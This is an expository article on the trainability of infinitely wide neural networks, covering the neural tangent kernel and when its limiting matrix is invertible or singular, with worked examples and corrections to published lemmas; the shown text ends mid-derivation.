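# Trainability of infinitely wide neural networks: invertibility and condition number of the limiting kernel matrix

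## Wide networks and the kernel that governs their training

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output at the other. In an ordinary network, the NTK depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In an infinitely wide network, it is independent of those weights and stays constant, so one can compute the matrix of its values on all pairs of training inputs before training begins. This matrix determines which labels the network can fit and how quickly. Trainability here means the ability of gradient descent to fit the training labels in a practical number of steps, not performance on new data. It depends on whether the matrix is invertible and on its condition number, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

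### Networks, initialization and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x) of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, that also depends on a large collection θ of adjustable numbers called parameters. A fully connected network builds this function in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The width of a hidden layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of the network is its number of layers of weights.

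If the previous layer has N neurons with weighted sums h₁, …, h_N, then neuron i of the next layer has the weighted sum

zᵢ(x) = (σ_w/√N) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ(x)) + σ_b bᵢ.

In the first layer, the d coordinates of the input replace the φ(hⱼ), and d replaces N. The output is a weighted sum with no activation function applied to it. Before training, every Wᵢⱼ and bᵢ is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b² therefore set the scale of the random network, and the factor 1/√N keeps a sum of N random terms from growing with the width.

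Practitioners usually put these scale factors into the random draw instead of the formula. This leaves the starting network unchanged, but gradient descent then moves the layers at different relative speeds. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two versions train identically with a suitable choice of learning rate for each layer, so the results below do not depend on the convention.

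Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. For n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the squared loss is ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in time and follow a differential equation.

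### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

An n-by-n matrix A turns a list of n numbers into another such list. An eigenvector of A is a nonzero list v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. If A is symmetric, meaning that its entry in row i and column j equals its entry in row j and column i, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any list of n labels then splits into n pieces, one along each eigenvector, and A multiplies each piece by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a problem about n interacting quantities becomes n separate problems about one quantity each.

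### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes a step on the single training input xᵢ. The parameters move by −η(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter. To first order, this step changes the output at another input x by −η(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) times the inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(xᵢ). That inner product is the NTK:

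NTK(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

A simple example is the line f(x) = wx + βb, with trainable parameters w and b and a fixed constant β. Its gradient with respect to (w, b) is (x, β), so the NTK is xx′ + β². For training inputs 1 and −1, the kernel matrix has 1 + β² on the diagonal and β² − 1 off it. Its eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 2β² and corresponds to giving both inputs the same label, which the intercept fits. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 2 and corresponds to opposite labels, which the slope fits. The two eigenvalues are equal when β = 1, but are 0.02 and 2 when β = 0.1.

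The straight line is a special case, because its gradient does not involve w or b. If we add a nonlinearity φ, so that f(x) = φ(wx), the NTK becomes xx′φ′(wx)φ′(wx′), where φ′ is the derivative of φ. This depends on w, which is random at the start and changes at every step. For a real network, the NTK is a sum over all the parameters and looks unwieldy.

### Why the kernel stops moving at infinite width

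What rescues it is averaging. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey, work through the smallest case: a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input, f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢx). Differentiating with respect to each aᵢ and wᵢ gives

NTK(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢx)φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx)φ′(wᵢx′) xx′].

This is an average over N neurons, and at initialization the N terms are independent draws of the same random quantity. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to its expected value as N grows, regardless of the particular initialization.

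The same factor 1/√N keeps the kernel nearly constant during training. The derivative of f with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√N, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by about that much from a starting value of order 1. The weights of a very wide network therefore finish training close to their initial values. The output still changes by an amount of order 1, because there are roughly N weights and each one's movement changes the output by about 1/N.

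Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved two results about it for fully connected networks of any depth, letting the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. First, if φ is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the NTK at initialization converges in probability to a deterministic limiting kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variances at initialization. Second, if φ also has a bounded second derivative, the NTK stays at this limit throughout any training period over which the accumulated size of the error signal remains bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the error only shrinks. In the limit, a network with several outputs behaves like several single-output networks with the same kernel, so it is enough to consider one output in what follows.

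ReLU has a corner at zero, so the second theorem as stated does not cover it. Jacot and colleagues remark that the smoothness assumptions simplify the proofs but do not seem strictly necessary, and they use ReLU in their experiments. In one experiment, they compared networks of depth 4 whose hidden layers had either 500 or 10,000 neurons. After 200 steps, the NTK of the narrower networks had visibly inflated, while that of the wider ones had hardly changed.

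Lee and colleagues extended the result to gradient descent with finite steps and to hidden layers that widen together. If the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training data is positive and the learning rate is below a threshold, the trained network stays within a distance of order 1/√N of its linearization at all times. The linearization is the first-order expansion of f in the parameters around their starting values. It is linear in the parameters, though usually not in the input.

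In the kernel regime, the NTK stays nearly constant during training, so the network behaves like this linear model. Many authors call this lazy training, a name that implies a criticism. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) argues that this regime "cannot be the crux of deep learning" because the hidden layers learn no features of the data when the kernel is frozen. This objection concerns how much the limit can explain about practical networks, whose kernels change to varying degrees, but it does not affect the mathematics of the limit.

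### Two recursions

At infinite width, the central limit theorem makes the outputs f(x) and f(x′) of a randomly initialized network jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance is the covariance kernel K(x, x′), also called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Radford Neal established this for a single hidden layer in 1994. For deeper networks, one obtains the limiting kernel layer by layer, together with a second kernel.

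The covariance kernel of the first layer is

K₁(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/d + σ_b²,

and each further layer transforms it by

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b².

The Gaussian variables u and v have mean zero and represent the weighted sum of one neuron in layer l at the inputs x and x′. Their variances are Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′), their covariance is Kₗ(x, x′), and E denotes the expected value. The first term is the average product of the activations at the two inputs, scaled by the weight variance. The second comes from the bias, which is the same for every input and so makes outputs more alike.

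The limiting kernel starts from Θ₁ = K₁ and follows

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] Θₗ(x, x′).

Jacot and colleagues stated this with weight variance 1. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives the version for any weight variance.

The first term, Kₗ₊₁, comes from training the last layer. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight Wⱼ is (σ_w/√N)φ(hⱼ(x)). Multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ and summing over j gives σ_w² times the average of φ(hⱼ(x))φ(hⱼ(x′)). The last bias adds σ_b², and the total is Kₗ₊₁.

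The second term comes from training all the earlier layers. A change in an early parameter reaches the output only through the neurons of layer l, so the chain rule multiplies its effect through neuron j by the slope φ′(hⱼ) and the weight Wⱼ. In the limit, the kernel between two different neurons of layer l is zero, so only products of a neuron with itself remain. The squares Wⱼ² average to 1, so the second term equals Θₗ times σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)].

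For some activation functions the expectations have closed forms. Lee and colleagues give them for ReLU and for erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh. With ReLU, if u and v both have variance q and α is the angle whose cosine is their correlation, then

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (q/2π)(sin α + (π − α) cos α) and E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] = (π − α)/2π.

As an example, suppose σ_w² = 2, there is no bias, and two perpendicular inputs each have squared length d. In the first layer, both kernels are 2 on the diagonal, where an input is paired with itself, and 0 off the diagonal, where the two inputs are paired with each other. After one hidden layer, K is still 2 on the diagonal but has risen to 2/π, about 0.64, off it. The limiting kernel is 2 + 1·2 = 4 on the diagonal and 0.64 off it. A second hidden layer raises these to 6 and about 1.37, so the off-diagonal value has grown from 0 to almost a quarter of the diagonal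 value.

### The equation for the training outputs

The kernel matrix Θ, written without a subscript, is the n-by-n matrix of limiting-kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. It is symmetric, and it has no negative eigenvalues because vᵀΘv, for any real vector v, is the limit of the squared length of the combined gradient Σᵢ vᵢ∇f(xᵢ).

Under gradient flow with the squared loss, the parameters obey

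dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

The output at training input xⱼ changes at the rate ∇f(xⱼ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second produces an inner product of gradients for every pair of inputs, which at infinite width is an entry of Θ. With f_t for the list of n training outputs at time t and y for the list of labels,

df_t/dt = −ηΘ(f_t − y).

The parameters have dropped out. Since Θ is constant, the equation is linear, and its solution is

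f_t = y + e^(−ηΘt)(f₀ − y).

The matrix exponential e^(−ηΘt) has the same eigenvectors as Θ, and its eigenvalues are e^(−ηλt), where λ is an eigenvalue of Θ. The initial error f₀ − y therefore splits into components along the eigenvectors, and each component decays exponentially and independently at rate ηλ. A component whose eigenvalue is zero never shrinks. When training takes finite steps, each step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ. If the loss is an average over the data rather than a sum, Θ gains a factor of 1/n, which slows every component equally and doesn't change the ratios between eigenvalues.

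The straight-line model with β = 0.1 shows how unequal eigenvalues affect training. Let the labels at inputs 1 and −1 be 3 and 1, the starting outputs 0, and η = 1. The labels split into 2·(1, 1) plus 1·(1, −1). By time t = 5, the error in the second component has shrunk to e^(−10) of its initial size, while the error in the first is still e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, of its initial size. The outputs are then about 1.19 and −0.81, so their difference is almost exactly the correct value of 2, but their average is only about 0.19 when it should also be 2.

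Jacot and colleagues tested the same prediction on 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They approximated the limiting kernel with a network of width 10,000 and found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, after dividing by the number of images. They then set a target that differed from the network's starting function only along the second eigenvector. In theory, the outputs should move to such a target in a straight line, with an error proportional to e^(−0.00108t). Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones stayed closer to the line and to the predicted error curve. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to the inflation of the NTK in narrow networks.

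The closed-form solution applies only to the squared loss. The same kernel governs training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but the error enters the equation nonlinearly and one has to solve it numerically.

### From signal propagation to the kernel

The idea of judging trainability before training predates the NTK. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues followed pairs of inputs through deep random networks by iterating the covariance recursion above. Nearby inputs either merge or separate with depth. The weight and bias variances determine which happens through a single number, χ₁, the factor by which a small squared distance between two inputs grows or shrinks per layer.

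Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) reasoned in *Deep Information Propagation* that a network cannot learn to tell inputs apart if the difference between them vanishes before the output. The recursion gives a depth scale over which the correlation between two inputs settles to a limit that does not depend on the inputs. They trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training succeeded when the depth did not greatly exceed this scale.

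That was a correlation backed by a plausible mechanism. The theory described random networks before training. In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020) point out that it offered no link to gradient descent. They also cite earlier work that fits the theory poorly because it trained deep tanh networks beyond the depth at which the covariance kernel reaches its limit, although those networks failed on new data.

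The NTK's recursion contains the covariance kernel as one term. The other term contains the factor σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], which equals χ₁ for two identical inputs deep in the network. The quantities that Poole and colleagues had used to describe an untrained network therefore also determine the matrix in the training equation, and so the rate at which each part of the error decays. Hayou and colleagues used this connection to study how the kernel matrix approaches a singular matrix as depth grows, and Xiao and colleagues used it to propose the kernel matrix's condition number as a measure of trainability.

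## Why a singular kernel matrix leaves some labels unfitted

A symmetric matrix is singular (has no inverse) exactly when one of its eigenvalues is zero. If the kernel matrix Θ is singular, there is a nonzero vector v, with one entry for each training input, such that Θv = 0. We call v a null direction of Θ. Gradient descent cannot change the error along a null direction, so the network cannot fit some sets of labels, however long it trains.

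The straight-line model f(x) = wx + βb shows this with three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1. Its outputs at these inputs always lie on a line, so f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) is zero for every w and b. The kernel matrix, with entries xx′ + β², therefore has the null direction v = (1, −2, 1). Training fits the labels 0, 1, 2, which lie on a line. With the labels 0, 1, 0, it ends at the outputs ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, the best fit a line can give. An infinitely wide network with a singular kernel matrix also can't fit some labels, even though it has infinitely many parameters.

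### The error along a null direction

For the squared loss, the error along an eigenvector of Θ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt). In a null direction λ is zero and the factor is 1, so

vᵀ(f_t − y) = vᵀ(f₀ − y).

If v has length 1, this number is the component of the error along v. It doesn't change with t, so the length of the whole error is always at least the number's absolute value.

At infinite width, vᵀΘv = 0 means that the weighted sum of parameter gradients Σᵢ vᵢ∇f(xᵢ) is zero, so no small change to the parameters changes Σᵢ vᵢf(xᵢ). In the kernel regime the network is linear in its parameters, so larger changes don't affect this sum either. Changing the learning rate or training on a random subset of the examples at each step doesn't help, because each step still changes the training outputs by a linear combination of the columns of Θ, and v is orthogonal to every column.

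### Why the random start cannot help

An untrained network has random outputs, so the formula seems to allow vᵀf₀ to equal vᵀy by chance, which would make the error along v zero from the start. A step in a proof by Jacot and colleagues rules this out. They use the step to show that Θ is invertible whenever the covariance kernel gives an invertible matrix, but it also applies when Θ is singular.

The recursion for the limiting kernel gives Θ = K + P, where K is the covariance kernel's matrix on the training inputs and P comes from training the earlier layers. P is the entry-by-entry product of the shallower network's kernel matrix and a matrix of averaged slope products. Both of these matrices are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues. P is positive semidefinite too, because the entry-by-entry product of two covariance matrices A and B is also a covariance matrix,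 and no covariance matrix has a negative eigenvalue. If two independent lists of mean-zero random numbers, gᵢ and hᵢ, have covariance matrices A and B, then the products gᵢhᵢ have covariances AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ.

In a null direction, therefore,

0 = vᵀΘv = vᵀKv + vᵀPv,

and since neither term on the right can be negative, both are zero. But vᵀKv is the variance of vᵀf₀, because the starting outputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K. A random number with mean zero and variance zero is zero with probability 1. The starting outputs thus have no component along v, and the error there is exactly −vᵀy before, during and after training. The straight-line model behaves in the same way: whatever random values w and b take at the start, the three outputs already lie on a line.

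### Which labels the network can fit

The labels can be split into two parts, y = y_r + y₀, where y₀ lies in the null space of Θ and y_r is orthogonal to it. As training continues, the outputs converge to y_r, leaving y₀ unfitted and a final loss of ½|y₀|².

The network can therefore fit every possible labelling only if Θ is invertible. If Θ has a null direction v and the labels are y = v, the outputs converge to zero at every training input and so do not match the labels.

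In the infinite-width limit with the squared loss, an invertible kernel matrix is also sufficient for training to fit any labels. All its eigenvalues are then positive, so every component of the error decays to zero from any starting point. With finite steps, this also requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

A network with a singular kernel matrix still fits any labels whose null part is zero. These labels form a space with as many dimensions as Θ has nonzero eigenvalues, so labels made of continuous random noise lie outside this space with probability 1. Real labels are not random noise, and their null part can be zero. For example, suppose a training set contains the same photograph twice. The two copies have identical rows in Θ, which makes the matrix singular, with a null direction that is 1 on one copy, −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere. If both copies have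 the same label, this null direction does not prevent the network from fitting the labels. If one has the label 0 and the other 1, and Θ has no other null direction, both outputs converge to ½.

### Two inputs, then n

The smallest example of a network that gives every input the same output has two training inputs and a 2 × 2 kernel matrix with every entry equal to 1. The model f(x) = b, where b is a single trainable constant, has this kernel. The matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0 respectively. Both outputs start at the same value s, by the argument about random initialization.

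With labels (1, 1), both outputs follow 1 + (s − 1)e^(−2ηt) and converge to 1, so training succeeds even though the matrix is singular. With labels (1, −1), both outputs follow se^(−2ηt) and converge to 0. The second output should end up 2 below the first, but the two stay equal throughout training. The loss falls from 1 + s² to 1, entirely because training removes the random offset s. If s = 0, training changes nothing. With labels (3, 1), which combine the two cases, both outputs converge to 2, so the network learns the average of the labels but not their difference.

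For n inputs, let every entry of Θ be the same positive number c. The all-ones list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue nc, and every list whose entries add up to zero is a null direction, which leaves n − 1 independent directions along which nothing changes. Each output follows

ȳ + (s − ȳ)e^(−ηnct),

where ȳ is the average label. The network learns this one number, and the final loss is ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)². Consider a data set with ten equally common classes and a network with ten outputs, each of which should be 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Every output converges to 0.1 on every image, and the network has no basis for preferring one class to another.

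The kernel matrices of some deep networks approach this matrix. In the ordered phase, where inputs become alike with depth, Xiao and colleagues show that all the entries tend to c = q*/(1 − χ₁), where q* is the limiting variance of the outputs. Hayou and colleagues state a constant limit for the chaotic phase as well, but their argument fails on the diagonal. For an input paired with itself, each deep layer multiplies the kernel by χ₁, which is above 1 in that phase, so the diagonal entries keep growing. If the diagonal entries are a and all the others are c, the eigenvalue for lists that add up to zero is a − c. Constant entries off the diagonal therefore make the matrix singular only if the diagonal entries have the same value. Consistent with this, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) finds the matrix well-conditioned in the chaotic phase and close to singular in the ordered phase.

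### How the condition entered the literature

Jacot and colleagues stated only that invertibility is sufficient, but for a broader class of losses. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the training outputs, which for the squared loss is f_t − y. Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −ηgᵀΘg. If all the eigenvalues of Θ are positive, the loss falls whenever g is nonzero. For a convex loss that is bounded below, Jacot and colleagues conclude that training converges to a global minimum. If Θ is singular, the loss also stops falling when g is a null direction of Θ, so training can stall with error remaining.

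Their solution for the squared loss includes a null part that never decays. The solution describes whole functions, not only the n training outputs, so the null part also includes functions that are zero at every training input. Some of the random starting function therefore survives at new inputs even when Θ is invertible and the network fits all its training labels.

Hayou and colleagues turned the condition into an equivalence. Assuming only that the starting outputs differ from the labels, their lemma states that the training error goes to zero if and only if the kernel matrix is non-singular, and that in the singular case the error stays above some positive constant. This is too strong as worded. The proof takes the constant to be the starting error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, but that error may itself be zero. In the two-input example with labels (1, 1) and starting outputs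 (0, 0), the lemma's assumption holds and the matrix is singular, yet the error goes to zero. A correct version is that the error goes to zero for all labellings if and only if the matrix is non-singular, and that in the singular case it stays above a positive constant if the labels have a nonzero null part.

Training with a singular matrix gives well-defined outputs everywhere, though some of them may be wrong. They also argue that training is possible only with an invertible matrix, because their formula for the output at a new input contains the inverse of Θ, but that inverse comes from how they write the solution, and the training equation does not need it. If v is a null direction, the cancelling gradients also make Σᵢ vᵢΘ(x, xᵢ) zero for any new input x, so the constant error along v does not affect the prediction there.

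Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) then applied the condition to graph convolutional networks in *Towards Deepening Graph Neural Networks*. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and repeatedly average each node's features with those of its neighbours. Citing the lemma, they write that a network is trainable only if its limiting kernel matrix is non-singular. They prove that all entries of the matrix approach a common value as depth grows, and conclude that the training error of an infinitely deep network stays above a positive constant. Their proof has the same gap, because the constant is zero if all the training nodes have the same label. In practice the training nodes belong to at least two classes, so the labels do have a null part and the conclusion holds at infinite depth. At a finite depth the eigenvalues may be small but positive,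 in which case the network can fit the labels but may need a long time to do so.

Graph networks can also have a singular kernel matrix at any depth. Suppose two nodes are linked to each other and have all their other neighbours in common. The first averaging step gives them identical features, so their rows in Θ are identical, as with the duplicate photograph. Again, the network can fit both labels only if they are the same.

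### Classification and networks of finite width

Huang and colleagues remark that their conclusion extends to cross-entropy. Part of the argument carries over to any loss, because the outputs still change only by linear combinations of the columns of Θ, so vᵀf_t stays constant. If Θ is the all-ones matrix, every input has the same output at all times, so no loss can make the network separate two classes.

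For other singular matrices, a constant vᵀf_t rules out certain exact outputs but need not prevent correct classification. In the earlier example of fitting a line at the inputs −1, 0 and 1, no line fits the labels −1, 1 and 1 exactly. Training with the squared loss therefore leaves an error, but the outputs converge to −⅔, ⅓ and 4⁄3, which all have the correct sign. With cross-entropy, the loss even approaches zero, because the line can separate the two classes and training makes it ever steeper.

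At finite width, the sufficient condition also requires the kernel matrix to stay non-singular throughout training. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, write that many convergence proofs establish this by showing that the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical NTK matrix is positive at the start, then using a large enough width to keep it positive. They note that this is harder when the network learns features, since the kernel then moves far from its initial value. *Tensor Programs II* (2020), which extends the NTK limit to a wide range of architectures, infers from a non-singular limiting kernel that a sufficiently wide network can fit any training data.

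A positive smallest eigenvalue also affects which labels a network can represent, regardless of training. If the empirical NTK matrix of a finite network is invertible at parameters θ, then for any labels y there is a direction u in parameter space along which the training outputs change at rates y₁, …, yₙ. For small δ, subtracting the training outputs at θ from those at θ + δu and dividing by δ therefore gives values close to y. Two copies of the network side by side can compute this scaled difference, so a network of twice the width can match any real labels as closely as desired.

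*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves a result of this kind for deep ReLU networks without biases. It is enough for one layer, anywhere in the network, to have order n neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and the other layers can be much narrower. This shows that parameters fitting the labels exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. A singular limiting kernel does not rule out such parameters in a finite network, whose gradients can change during training.

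## Which activations and data give an invertible kernel matrix

A kernel is strictly positive definite on a set of inputs if, for every finite choice of distinct inputs from that set, the kernel matrix Θ satisfies vᵀΘv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. This makes Θ invertible. The limiting kernel always satisfies vᵀΘv ≥ 0, and it is strictly positive definite for a fully connected network with biases, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function. The exceptions to invertibility are polynomial activations, including linear ones, some networks without biases, and data sets with repeated inputs.

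### The proof for inputs on a sphere

Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is strictly positive definite on inputs of equal norm if the network has biases and φ is Lipschitz and not a polynomial. The kernel matrix is the sum of the covariance kernel's matrix K and a positive semidefinite matrix, so it is invertible whenever K is.

Invertibility passes from one layer to the next. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the weighted sums of one neuron in layer l at the n inputs, which are Gaussian with covariance Kₗ. The recursion gives

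vᵀKₗ₊₁v = σ_w² E[(Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ))²] + σ_b² (Σᵢ vᵢ)².

If Kₗ is invertible, (u₁, …, uₙ) can fall near any point of n-dimensional space. The expectation is then zero only if Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ) = 0 for every choice of u₁, …, uₙ. Changing u₁ alone leaves the other terms fixed, so v₁φ(u₁) must be constant. Since φ is not constant, v₁ = 0, and the same argument shows that every other entry of v is zero.

This argument cannot start at the first layer, because K₁ = σ_w² (x·x′)/d + σ_b² has rank at most d + 1. The first nonlinearity has to make the matrix invertible, and the proof of this uses Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, one of each degree, such that E[hⱼ(z)hₖ(z′)] is ρᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise, where z and z′ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Let q be the common value of K₁(x, x), and expand φ(√q z) = Σₖ aₖhₖ(z). Then

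E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = Σₖ aₖ²ρᵏ.

Because φ is not a polynomial, infinitely many of the aₖ are nonzero. The correlation is ρ = At + B, where t = x·x′, A and B are positive constants, and B is proportional to the bias variance. Expanding (At + B)ᵏ gives every power of t from 0 to k a positive coefficient. The covariance kernel after one hidden layer is therefore a power series in t whose coefficients are all positive.

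Jacot and colleagues finish their proof with the classical theorem that a power series in x·x′ is strictly positive definite on spheres of every dimension exactly when infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. Here every power has a positive coefficient, so a shorter argument works. The kernel (x·x′)ᵐ is the inner product of two lists, each containing all products of m coordinates of one input. If vᵀKv = 0, the contribution of each power is therefore zero, which implies Σᵢ vᵢ(z·xᵢ)ᵐ = 0 for every vector z and every m. Because the inputs are distinct, some z makes the numbers tᵢ = z·xᵢ all different. For that z, Σᵢ vᵢp(tᵢ) = 0 for every polynomial p. A polynomial that equals 1 at t₁ and 0 at the other tᵢ gives v₁ = 0, and the same argument shows that the other vᵢ are zero.

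### Inputs of any length

*The positivity of the neural tangent kernel* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2025) removed the restriction to inputs on a sphere. For networks with biases, its result requires only that the inputs are distinct and that φ is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial.

For a smooth φ, their argument is short. If the matrix after one hidden layer is singular, then Σᵢ vᵢφ(w·xᵢ + b) = 0 for all weights w and biases b. Along a direction z with distinct tᵢ = z·xᵢ, this becomes Σᵢ vᵢφ(stᵢ + b) = 0 for all numbers s and b. Differentiate once with respect to s and once with respect to b, then subtract tₙ times the second result from the first. The last term cancels, leaving

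Σᵢ vᵢ(tᵢ − tₙ)φ′(stᵢ + b) = 0,

where the sum now has n − 1 terms. After n − 1 such steps, a single term remains:

v₁(t₁ − t₂)…(t₁ − tₙ) φ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(st₁ + b) = 0.

Either v₁ = 0 or the (n − 1)th derivative of φ is zero everywhere, in which case φ is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Carvalho and colleagues use finite differences instead of derivatives, which makes the proof longer.

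The same calculation applies to polynomial activations when the data set is small. If φ has degree m, its mth derivative is a nonzero constant, so a network with biases has an invertible kernel matrix on any m + 1 distinct inputs.

### Where invertibility fails

Duplicate inputs make Θ singular for every architecture. Even with distinct inputs, Θ is singular when the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, as functions of the input, span fewer dimensions than there are training inputs.

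For a linear network, with φ(z) = z, of depth L and without biases, the recursion gives Θ(x, x′) = Lσ_w²ᴸ(x·x′)/d. The kernel matrix therefore has rank at most d, however many layers and neurons the network has. With biases, the rank is at most d + 1. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a linear network's kernel matrix is singular on any 786 images.

With a squared activation, φ(z) = z², and two-dimensional inputs, a two-layer network without biases computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x)², up to a constant factor. Its derivatives with respect to aⱼ and the entries of wⱼ are all combinations of the three functions x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The kernel matrix therefore has rank at most 3, and any four inputs make it singular. Take four points on the unit circle at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The kernel is proportional to |x|²|x′|² + 6(x·x′)², so the matrix, up to a constant factor, has the rows

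(7, 4, 1, 4), (4, 7, 4, 1), (1, 4, 7, 4) and (4, 1, 4, 7).

Multiplying it by (1, −1, 1, −1) gives zero, so training cannot fit labels that alternate between 1 and −1 around the half-circle.

Adding biases enlarges the span to all polynomials of degree at most 2 in two variables. This space has dimension six, so seven inputs make the matrix singular. A second hidden layer raises the degree to 4. At any fixed depth, a network with a polynomial activation computes polynomials of bounded degree in the input, so a large enough data set always makes the matrix singular. The condition that φ is not a polynomial is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, unless the number of inputs is restricted.

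### Networks without biases

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x) at any depth, because doubling the input doubles every weighted sum. Its gradient with respect to the parameters also doubles, so a data set containing both x and 2x gives a singular kernel matrix. For non-polynomial activations, Carvalho and colleagues prove that the kernel matrix of a network without biases is invertible if no input is a multiple of another.

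Normalizing all inputs to the same length still allows opposite pairs x and −x, which can make the kernel matrix of a two-layer ReLU network without biases singular. ReLU satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so f(x) − f(−x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x) up to a constant factor, which is linear in x. If the data contain opposite pairs ±p₁, …, ±pₖ with Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ = 0 and some cᵢ nonzero, then the vector with entries cᵢ at pᵢ, −cᵢ at −pᵢ and zero elsewhere is in the null space of the kernel matrix.

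Li (2020) proves in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* that the two-layer ReLU kernel matrix is singular on any set consisting of more than d opposite pairs of points in d dimensions, because more than d directions in d dimensions are always linearly dependent. For example, the kernel matrix is singular on the six corners of a regular hexagon centred at the origin in two dimensions. The vector of labels that alternate between 1 and −1 around the hexagon is in the null space of the kernel matrix.

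Li also states that the kernel matrix is invertible if the data set has at most d opposite pairs. This is true when the pairs point in linearly independent directions, but not in general. For example, the same hexagon placed in three-dimensional space has three opposite pairs, which is within the limit of d = 3, but the matrix is still singular.

A bias acts like an extra input coordinate fixed at a constant value. For nonzero x, the inputs x and −x become (x, 1) and (−x, 1), which are not multiples of each other. With biases, the kernel matrix is therefore invertible even if the data contains any number of opposite pairs.

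Extra layers can also help. Let t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs of equal length. After one ReLU layer without biases, their correlation is

1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) + …,

where all the later powers are even. The missing odd powers allow the null direction on the hexagon. The second hidden layer applies the same series to this correlation. Since the correlation now has a positive constant term and a positive linear term, raising it to infinitely many even powers produces every power of t, as the bias did above. ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers are therefore strictly positive definite on the sphere even without biases.

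For a tanh network without biases, a single pair of opposite inputs x and −x makes the kernel matrix singular, however deep the network is. This is because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the network satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) at every depth. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) determines which eigenvalues of the kernel on a sphere are positive for general activation functions and depths, and treats polynomials separately.

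### Similar gradients force a small eigenvalue

These theorems do not give a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. No such bound could hold for all distinct inputs, because the eigenvalues depend continuously on the inputs and the smallest one is zero when two inputs are equal.

The model gradient angle γ of two inputs is the angle between the network's parameter gradients at those inputs. If the gradients have lengths a and b, the kernel matrix has a² and b² on the diagonal for the two inputs and ab cos γ off it. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is the minimum of vᵀΘv over all v of length 1. Choose v to be b/√(a² + b²) at the first input, −a/√(a² + b²) at the second, and zero elsewhere. Then

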